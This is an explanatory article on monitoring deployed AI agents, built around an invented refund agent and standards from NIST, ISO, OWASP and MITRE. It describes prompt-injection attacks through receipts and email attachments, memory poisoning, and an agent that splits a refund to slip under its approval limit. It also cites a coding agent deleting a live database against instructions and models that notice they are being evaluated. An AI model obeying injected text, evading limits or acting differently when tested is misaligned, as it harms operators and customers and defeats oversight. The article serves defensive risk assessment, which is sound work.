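# Measuring and monitoring the trustworthiness of autonomous AI agents over time

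## What it means for a deployed agent to be trustworthy

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, with limited human direction. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. Companies test agents before releasing them, but the agents then work for months on cases nobody specified in advance, while the software and people around them change. Monitoring an agent's trustworthiness means gathering evidence throughout its deployment that it still does what the people who depend on it can reasonably expect.

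### The agent, its harness and its behaviour

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and limits. Some engineers call the harness the scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula agent = model + harness, which an engineering series from the software company LangChain made popular in early 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, cites the documentation of Anthropic's coding product, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what information the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it stops. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and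 testing only the model leaves much of the agent untested.

Permissions and sandboxing are easy to confuse, but either can fail while the other works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary that the software enforces, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking.

The following invented example illustrates the remaining terms. An online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent has tools to read orders and the refund policy, issue refunds through the shop's payment service, write to the customer and pass a case to an employee. Its permissions let it open only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and refund up to $100 without approval. Its rules allow a refund only within 30 days of delivery, for no more than the customer paid, and only to the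 card used for the purchase. It must never tell one customer anything about another.

A minor failure would be giving a $20 refund for a lamp on day 32. A severe one would be emailing a customer's home address to a stranger, or issuing several hundred refunds for nonexistent orders before anyone notices. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic, so a count of failures that ignores severity is misleading.

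A trace is the ordered record of one agent run: the customer's message, each tool call with its result, and the reply. A violation is an action that breaks a stated rule, whether or not harm follows. If the agent opens a stranger's order by mistake, closes it, and then answers the right customer correctly, the trace contains a violation even though the reply is perfect. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) therefore assess agents on the whole sequence of actions, whereas they assess plain language models on outputs.

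The baseline is the measured behaviour of the version the shop approved, such as the share of tasks with a violation and the share the agent passes to employees. Drift is a change in the agent's behaviour, inputs or surroundings relative to that baseline. Drift is not always a fault. For example, more people return gifts without a receipt after the winter holidays, so the agent may correctly pass more cases to employees.

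Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with tiny print saying a manager has already approved a full refund. Cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of this risk in joint guidance in May 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, every outside data source, tool and memory system an agent relies on gives attackers another way in.

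### What trustworthiness consists of

ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies for technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence, so an agent that behaves impeccably but leaves no records does not meet the definition, because nobody can show that it behaved well. The vocabulary lists fifteen characteristics, from accountability to usability, but only as examples, and which ones apply depends on the context.

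The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a shorter list. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics. For the refund agent they come to roughly this:

- Valid and reliable: it decides requests correctly, and goes on doing so.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment (here, mostly other people's money).
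- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and copes when the payment service goes down.
- Accountable and transparent: customers can learn that an AI system handled their request, and somebody at the shop answers for the result.
- Explainable and interpretable: an employee can find out how the agent arrived at a refusal, and why.
- Privacy-enhanced: it reads and reveals no more about a customer than the request needs.
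- Fair, with harmful bias managed: a customer who writes poor English gets a refund on the same terms as one who writes well.

NIST treats the first as the base for the others, and warns that improving the characteristics one at a time will not do, since they pull against each other. Full traces help the shop to account for a refusal, for example, and they also pile up customers' personal data. Nor can strength in one make up for weakness in another: trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Raza and colleagues built this idea into their scoring. They report eight dimensions separately instead of averaging them, and a rate of unsafe actions of 20% or more puts the whole safety dimension in the lowest band. (A shop that lets an agent pay out money would want a far stricter limit than that.)

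The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI may change, because NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice at the front of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Trust, reliability, security and the user's intent

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can change without the other. An employee who has seen no bad refund from an agent for a month may stop checking because she trusts it more, even though the agent has not improved. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That figure measures trust and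 can't be used to work out any system's failure rate. They compare the problem to buying a car, where a sensible buyer relies on tests, certificates and the record of incidents on the road rather than the dealer's word. They go further than most by calling for evidence, in high-stakes settings, that a system does good as well as avoids harm.

Reliability is the part of trustworthiness that concerns consistent, robust and predictable performance with bounded harm from failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) derives these four elements from safety-critical engineering. Raza and colleagues instead place reliability under robustness and make safety a separate dimension, so anyone comparing two "reliability" scores has to check what each one includes. Under either definition, an agent can be reliable and still untrustworthy. For example, the refund agent could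 consistently demand extra proof from every customer with a foreign surname, which would be unfair.

Security, for ISO/IEC, is resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts designed to harm a system. An agent can cause damage with no attacker present. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the same point from a NIST workshop on AI incidents, that a technically secure system may still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. US guidance of October 2026 turns the difference into a definition. A control incident, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains it, is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards, and actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed. So if the tiny print on the receipt produces a refund, the shop has a security failure. If the agent finds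 by itself a way round the $100 limit, the shop may have a control incident. (The guidance has "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to an executive order that has federal agencies use this term for artificial intelligence in general; it implies no level of capability.)

Alignment with the user's intent is narrower than trustworthiness in another way. The refund agent's user is the customer, and many customers want refunds that the policy does not allow. An agent that followed only their wishes would approve those refunds. The shop is also a stakeholder, as is the person whose stolen card paid for an order. The agent's rules are the shop's attempt to reconcile what they all expect. Good aims are also not enough, because an agent can pursue exactly what the shop wants and still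 misread a delivery date.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Part of the trouble is that a small test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000. A test of 200 independent cases would have about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of showing no violations. In use, at about 1,000 tasks a day, the agent would break the rule about once a day.

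An agent can also treat the same case differently on two occasions. Suppose a customer writes on day 29 that a jacket arrived "a bit worn". The agent might refund her on one run and ask for a photograph on the next, and a test that runs the case once would record only one of these behaviours. This variation arises partly because a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can lead to a different tool call later. Rabanser and colleagues also mention floating-point non-determinism as a source of variation. Small differences in computer arithmetic can change which fragment is chosen when two are almost equally probable, even if random selection is turned off.

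The parts of a deployed agent also change over time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports that practitioners struggle to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. If the refund agent's vendor replaces the model, the new one might count the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. It may be better at nearly everything else, but Rabanser and colleagues stress that gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in reliability. A tool can also change while the model stays the same. If the payment service starts to read amounts in dollars instead of cents, a request for "4000" that used to refund $40 will refund $4,000.

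The data change when the shop starts selling fresh food and receives requests about spoiled fish, which no test case covered. The users change when someone on a bargain-hunters' forum posts the exact wording that gets a refund without a photograph. One participant in NIST's workshops observed that the stakes depend on who is using a system, giving children and doctors as examples.

Permissions tend to widen. For example, an employee raises the limit from $100 to $500 for the holiday rush, and nobody lowers it in January. Mondaq's summary of the May 2026 guidance lists this scope creep among the risks of giving an agent more access than its task needs. Operators can also be wrong about what access an agent has. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, describes a 2026 incident in which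 Anthropic's models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use. Tests before release are still needed to provide a baseline. But even a flawless test captures a single moment, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues put it, and trustworthiness is a continuous property.

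### Monitoring after release

By 2008, software teams were converging on DevOps, a way of working that builds automated checks into the whole life of a program, and a counterpart for machine learning followed. Rao and colleagues judge that such tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. They define the post-deployment period as the time after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. Under this definition, a yearly review of 50 traces and an alarm that checks every refund both count as monitoring. Rao and colleagues cover only the system and whatever interacts with it directly, and leave out measurements of the wider economy or society.

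NIST began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, and used three language models to suggest others. In April and May 2025 it held three virtual workshops, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. The publication's total is over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' opinions by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions, and the reading list grew to 87 papers with a cutoff in June 2025. The result is good evidence of what practitioners worried about in the first half of 2025, but it cannot show which kinds of monitoring work, and it predates the agent incidents of 2026.

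The six categories that came out of this are still a handy checklist. The questions on the right apply them to the refund agent.

| Category | What it measures | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Does it still refuse requests that arrive after day 30? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How long do customers wait when the payment service is slow? |
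| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do employees read the evidence in the cases it passes to them, or just click "approve"? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | How many messages carry hidden instructions, and how often does it follow them? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Do its refusals respect consumer law in every country where the shop sells? |
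| Large-scale impacts | Effects that reach well beyond the single case | If most shops used such agents, would people who argue badly in writing lose money? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A refund caused by a prompt injection, for example, is both a security problem and a functionality problem, because the agent has paid out against the policy. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. An operator who bases a monitoring plan only on published papers could therefore watch for attackers but pay too little attention to human factors, such as an employee who has stopped reading.

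The categories say what to look at and leave open the order of the work. For whoever runs the agent, or has to judge how well somebody else runs it, the steps are these:

1. Identify what could go wrong, and who might cause it.
2. Measure the agent's reliability before release, to set the baseline.
3. Record what the agent does once it is in use.
4. Estimate from those records how often it fails, and how badly.
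5. Detect changes relative to the baseline.
6. Decide how much the agent may do without approval, and revise that decision as evidence comes in.
7. Handle incidents and report them.
8. Meet the legal duties to monitor, and open the work to outside checks.

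## Identifying threats with the established frameworks

Standards bodies and security organizations have published frameworks for identifying what could go wrong with an agent, so operators don't have to start from scratch. These frameworks serve different purposes, and an operator who picks one at random may end up with a long list of attacks but no one assigned to stop them. A management framework sets out who must handle risk and by what process. A threat catalogue lists things that can go wrong. A threat-modelling method is a procedure for finding weak points in a particular design, and a control catalogue lists safeguards. The shop with the refund agent needs one of each kind.

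| Kind | Examples | What the shop puts in | What it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management framework | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 | Its aims, its staff and a list of its AI systems | Named owners, a process, a record of decisions |
| Threat catalogue | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, MITRE ATLAS | A rough description of the agent | Threats that might apply |
| Threat-modelling method | MAESTRO, MATRA | A diagram of the agent's data, tools and permissions | The routes by which a threat could do harm in this design, in order of importance |
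| Control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53 and its overlays | The threats that matter most | Safeguards, with identifiers that an auditor can check |

### Management frameworks

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF), released in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the whole organization, while the rest can apply to a single system. For the refund agent, governing means that the shop makes someone, such as the head of customer service, responsible for the agent and gives that person the power to switch it off. Mapping means writing down whom the agent affects, including the owner of a stolen card who has never heard of the shop. Measuring means finding out how often the agent breaks a rule. Managing means deciding what to do about it, and the shop may well accept a few wrong $20 refunds because checking every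 refund would cost more.

The framework applies to agents because its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", but none of its four functions is specific to them. One outcome under "manage" is a working plan for monitoring after deployment, with ways for users to appeal and for staff to override the system. But the shop must decide for itself what to measure, how often, and what level should cause concern.

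In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, with each action tied to one of the four functions. Two of the risk areas, confabulation (confident false statements) and information security (which includes prompt injection), apply directly to the refund agent. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. There is also a proposed agentic profile, which Dhiman attributes to the community rather than to NIST.

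ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. Dhiman describes it as following the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO's standards for quality and information security, with 38 controls under nine objectives in Annex A. Accredited bodies certify organizations against the standard, and certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year. Monitoring belongs to the "check" part of the cycle, and Annex C lists model drift as a source of risk. Because the standard governs an organization's processes, it contains little that is specific to any one type of system, including agents. A certificate is therefore evidence that the shop has a process for managing AI, but not that any particular refund was correct.

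ISO/IEC 23894 provides guidance rather than requirements. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on organizational risk management, to AI. A shop that already keeps a risk register under ISO 31000 could use the guidance to add the refund agent to that register instead of starting a separate one.

Some specialists want a risk management framework written for agents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field should work on. A risk management framework for agentic AI ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that would profit from such a framework, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason.

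### Threat catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, launched the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) in December 2025 as the 2026 edition. Its ten entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund agent.

| Entry | What it could mean for the refund agent |
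|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Tiny print on a receipt tells the agent that a manager has approved the refund |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | A customer talks the agent into forty small refunds on one order |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent logs in with an administrator's key, and a thief who gets the key can refund any order |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the parcel-tracking connector contains hostile code |
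| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Does not apply, because the agent has no tool that runs code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Someone gets "trusted buyer, no photographs needed" into an order's notes, and the agent reads it on every later request |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply while one agent handles each request alone |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | The tracking service wrongly marks 300 parcels as lost, and the agent refunds everyone who writes in |
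| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The agent passes on a $400 case with a confident summary, and the employee approves it without opening the photographs |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent splits a $180 refund into two of $90 to get under the $100 limit |

The shop should keep the two entries that do not apply in its records and note why they don't. If an engineer later gives the agent a tool for running scripts on spreadsheets, ASI05 becomes relevant immediately.

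Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that none of these risks is theoretical, and they name a case for six of the ten, but the cases differ in kind. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, the example for ASI01, as a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the victim. A vulnerability shows that an attack is possible, which is weaker evidence than a theft. The list also doesn't include how often each threat occurs, so the shop can't use its order to set priorities.

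MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It arranges attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and technique (the method of achieving it). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity for techniques, based on the evidence for them. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and attackers have used a "realized" one in an actual incident. An operator with too few engineers to address every technique could reasonably begin with the realized ones.

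The October 2025 version of ATLAS, 5.0.0, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, including new ones aimed at agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. Zenity, a security vendor that contributed to the work, counts 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in the first batch. Leung and colleagues give 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released a month later. The data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is version 2026.07. A threat list copied from ATLAS in the autumn of 2025 is already out of date, so whoever keeps the shop's list should note which version it came from.

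After release, the two catalogues give incidents and tests a common vocabulary, but neither measures a deployed agent. MITRE (2026) mapped the behaviour of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on and defenders could therefore usefully block. A separate MITRE project (2026) developed code that imitates attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The code lets the tester choose the model. If the shop had such a script for its refund agent, it could rerun the same attacks each time the vendor replaced the model.

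### Searching a particular design

A catalogue entry such as "goal hijack" applies to nearly every agent that reads text from strangers. The shop needs to know what a hijacked refund agent could do, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a method for this called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Its creator, Ken Huang, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst breaks the system into these layers, lists the threats to each, and then looks for threats that travel between them. In the shop, a false delivery date would start in the data layer, pass through the harness and end as a payment.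 The analyst then ranks the threats, chooses safeguards, and keeps watching for new threats as the system changes. Because evaluation and observability form their own layer, the analyst also considers attacks on the monitoring itself, such as someone deleting the refund agent's logs to hide other attacks.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, work in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its causes. Their method adapts NIST's general guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, and has four stages:

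1. Draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, marking where it crosses from untrusted to trusted parts.
2. Ask the business what it would cost if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rate the answer low, moderate or high.
3. For each serious harm, build an attack tree. The harm is at the root. Below it are the objectives that must all succeed for the harm to occur, then the techniques for each objective (this is where the catalogues come in), then the concrete routes in this system.
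4. Rate the likelihood of each route and combine the ratings.

The combination follows a simple rule. An attacker takes the easiest route to an objective, so the objective gets the highest likelihood among its routes. All the objectives have to succeed, so the harm gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives:

likelihood of the harm = minimum over objectives (maximum over routes)

A threat's risk score is its likelihood times its impact. Each is rated 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), so the score ranges from 1 to 9.

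Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on a developer who uses OpenClaw to run a booking platform and answer customers' email. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. This attack scored 9. Putting the agent's command-line tool in a sandbox without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send email or hide data in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would fetch automatically. The score fell to 3 only when they added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on the agent's replies. The likelihood of the injection remained high throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

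Suppose a shop applies the method to its refund agent (the ratings here are invented). The harm is that the agent pays refunds the policy forbids. For that to happen, text that the agent reads must change what it does, and the payment must go through. The text can arrive in a message, on a photographed receipt or in an order's notes, and the shop rates the likelihood high. The agent's own reading of the policy is the only check on refunds up to $100, so the second likelihood is high too. The impact is moderate, because one bad refund costs the shop little but a trick that works will soon be on a forum. The method uses the lower of the two likelihoods, so the score is 3 × 2 = 6. If the payment service itself checked the carrier's delivery date, the price paid and the card, and rejected any refund that broke the rules, the second likelihood would drop to low. The score would then be 1 × 2 =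 2, even though the agent would be as easy to fool as before.

These numbers rank risks but do not measure them. Van hamme and colleagues assigned their ratings by expert judgement, and suggest that results from attack tests or operational logs could improve them. Taking the minimum can also understate the danger when several moderate routes are combined. They have tried the method only on paper, for one single-agent system.

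### Control catalogues

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Its controls include access enforcement (AC-03), least privilege (AC-06), which means giving each user or program only the access it needs, event logging (AU-02) and continuous monitoring (CA-07). The payment service's check on refunds is an example of AC-03, and an auditor who has never seen an AI agent can verify it. OWASP's counterpart to least privilege for agents is "least agency", which the security vendor Aikido explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The shop could follow least privilege and still violate least agency by letting the agent decide alone on cases that an employee should see.

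What goes into a control catalogue is a decision about how serious a failure would be, and NIST provides ready-made selections, called baselines, for low, moderate and high impact. An overlay then adapts the controls to one kind of technology. (NIST's names invite confusion here. Its older Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, is a process for managing the security and privacy risks of any information system, as NIST explains, and is a different document from the AI RMF.)

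NIST has planned overlays for agents but has not yet published a draft of one. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), updated on 20 October 2026, still describes the single-agent and multi-agent use cases as proposed. Until that day, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The multi-agent use case covers several agents that coordinate their actions. The refund agent would fall under the single-agent overlay.

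The project's most advanced public document is an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that rank job applicants or forecast when a machine will break down. In that outline, NIST (2026) assigned agents to the last volume of the series, NISTIR 8605D. It planned to release the first drafts in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and the final versions of all volumes in 2027 if resources allow. The project page lists no draft later than the January outline.

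The outline shows what an agent overlay will probably look like. Each entry gives the control's identifier, whether the moderate baseline already includes it, the phases of the AI system's life in which it applies, any assumptions, and any changes or explanations needed for the technology. AC-06, for example, applies continuously and calls for finding the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". The candidate controls cover monitoring well, and include event logging, audit review, continuous monitoring and system monitoring. However, the overlays are written for organizations that already have a cybersecurity programme and have put the moderate baseline in place, so a small organization that has done neither would have to start with those.

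Two related NIST projects are also unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The other project, reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, is about giving agents their own identities.

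### The entry for one threat

Each kind of framework supplies part of the record the shop should keep for a threat. Here is the entry for prompt injection through a customer's message, again with invented figures.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Instructions in a customer's message or attachment make the agent request a refund that the policy forbids | OWASP ASI01 |
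| Risk | 6 without the safeguard, 2 with it | MATRA |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who can pause the agent; a payments engineer maintains the check | AI RMF, "govern" |
| Safeguard | The payment service checks date, amount and card against its own records and rejects forbidden refunds, whatever the agent asks for | SP 800-53, AC-03 and AC-06 |
| Signal to monitor | Rejected refund requests per day; messages that contain text addressed to the agent | SP 800-53, AU-02 and SI-04 |
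| Response | An employee reads the trace of every rejected request. Above ten rejections in a day, all refunds wait for an employee's approval until the owner lifts the restriction | AI RMF, "manage" |
| Review | After any change of model, tool or refund limit, and at each new edition of the OWASP list | AI RMF, "manage" |

The owner needs a baseline to interpret the first signal. If the approved version of the agent asked for a forbidden refund in two tasks out of 1,000, about two rejections a day are normal, and ten need an explanation. The cause may be an attack or a new model that counts the 30 days from the wrong date. The safeguard works equally well in both cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

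The second signal, a count of suspicious messages, gives the shop a chance to notice injections that never cause a rejection. For example, a customer might use one to get a refund on day 12 without the photograph that the agent would normally request. The payment service would pay because the date, amount and card are all in order. LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI assessments, describes goal hijack broadly enough to include this, as manipulation of an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways".

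### Failures with no attacker

An agent can do some of its most serious damage without anyone intending harm. In another of Van hamme and colleagues' scenarios, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid". As a result, paid and confirmed bookings disappear, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment software starts refunding completed transactions. The scenario scored 6, and giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered the score to 3. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that assessments of autonomous systems should always include accidental causes and treat them as rigorously as deliberate ones.

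Catalogues built around attackers have trouble accommodating such a failure. ATLAS classifies adversaries' goals and techniques, so it has no place for a mistake that involves no adversary. Wider coverage doesn't necessarily help. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out to join security and safety in one taxonomy, and defines AI safety broadly, as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and fairly. But the taxonomy consists of 19 attacker objectives with their techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content, so it doesn't cover a polite email confirming a refund to the wrong customer. NIST's overlays may have the same bias towards attacks, because NIST develops them by matching controls to its own taxonomy of attacks on AI.

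OWASP's list does better at covering failures that need no attacker. It includes cascading failures, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Their example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite an instruction to change nothing. The rogue agent entry would also cover the refund agent that splits a $180 refund in two. It fits less well when the agent misreads a delivery date, because that is a mistake rather than rogue behavior.

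The US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents covers part of this gap. National Law Review describes a control incident as one in which the AI system is the source, rather than the target as in a cybersecurity incident. The guidance gives unauthorized financial transactions as an example. A single misread date probably would not qualify, because the action has to be significant. The shop could therefore classify every attack and control incident correctly and still have no category for ordinary mistakes, which are its most common failure.

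Insurers have had reason to draw up broader lists of threats, because a loss costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They took many of the threats from OWASP and MITRE, but also included model drift, which can happen without an attacker. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered drift since 2018. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it shows which perils they recognize but not which claims they would pay.

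The shop can find its own accidental failures by going through the agent's tools and asking how each could go wrong with everyone acting in good faith. The agent might call the refund tool twice because the payment service was slow to confirm the first refund. It might refund a whole $80 order when only a $15 mug was broken, and the payment service would allow this because it breaks none of the written rules. Or it might refuse a customer whose jacket arrived torn on day 28, even though she is entitled to a refund under the policy. Payment checks can't catch that mistake because no payment is made. No attacker gains from it, and the shop saves money that day. The share of refusals that employees overturn after a complaint is worth tracking, but some customers will shop elsewhere without complaining, so an employee also has to read a sample of refusals that nobody complained about.

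## Measuring reliability before release to set a baseline

Once the shop knows what could go wrong with its refund agent, it needs to measure the agent's behavior before customers use it. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents don't yet fit this definition, because nobody can say precisely what counts as a failure or which requests and conditions an agent will encounter.

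As a working substitute, they propose twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues tried the measures on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program marks the final answer. In τ-bench (tau-bench), which is much closer to the refund agent's work, the agent handles an airline's customer service, another model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

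The protocol has these parts:

- The agent attempts every task five times under identical conditions. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is zero wherever the provider allows users to set it.
- It attempts five paraphrases of every task. GPT-4o wrote them to resemble real users' messages, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- It repeats the tasks while a program injects faults into 20% of its tool calls. Most of these are timeouts, server errors and refused connections.
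- It repeats them with altered tool formats. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", for example, and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also reads the traces and labels violations.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency shows whether the agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, then

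outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all runs agree, even if they all fail, and 0 if half succeed and half fail.

Suppose two versions of the refund agent both decide 80% of the test cases correctly. Version A decides each case correctly in four runs out of five, so each case scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Version B always gets the same 80% of cases right and the other 20% wrong, so p is always 1 or 0 and each case scores 1. Any request can go wrong with version A, but the shop might discover that version B fails only on gift returns and send them to an employee.

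The difference grows when the agent has to succeed repeatedly. If version A's runs are independent, it has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of getting a case right five times in a row. Version B still scores 80%, because it never fails the cases it can solve. This measure is called pass^k, and systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* traces it to the original τ-bench release. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, or the average of pᵏ over a set of tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k trials, and it reverses the ranking, with version A scoring 99.97% on pass@5 and version B only 80%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, but not a customer asking for a refund, who gets only one decision.

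*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also recommends reporting how often all repeated trials succeed, and counting a trial as a success only if the agent left the records correct and caused no side effects. It is safer to count the cases with five successes than to calculate 0.8⁵, because the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and they may not be. If the payment service goes down for an afternoon, for example, all five runs made that afternoon will fail.

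Scores from the preprint can't be compared with current ones because the formula for outcome consistency has changed. The earlier formula, set out in Princeton's *Methodology*, divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller when the runs disagreed. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25, so the score came to −0.25, which the program rounded up to 0. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded about half the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results dashboard, explains the correction.

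The corrected score still depends on the number of runs, because an inconsistent agent can get the same result on repeated runs by chance, and this is more likely when there are few runs. If version A has an underlying success rate of 80% on every case, its outcome consistency will average 0.57 with three runs and 0.49 with five, and will approach 0.36 as the number of runs grows. So the shop should use the same number of runs when it compares two versions.

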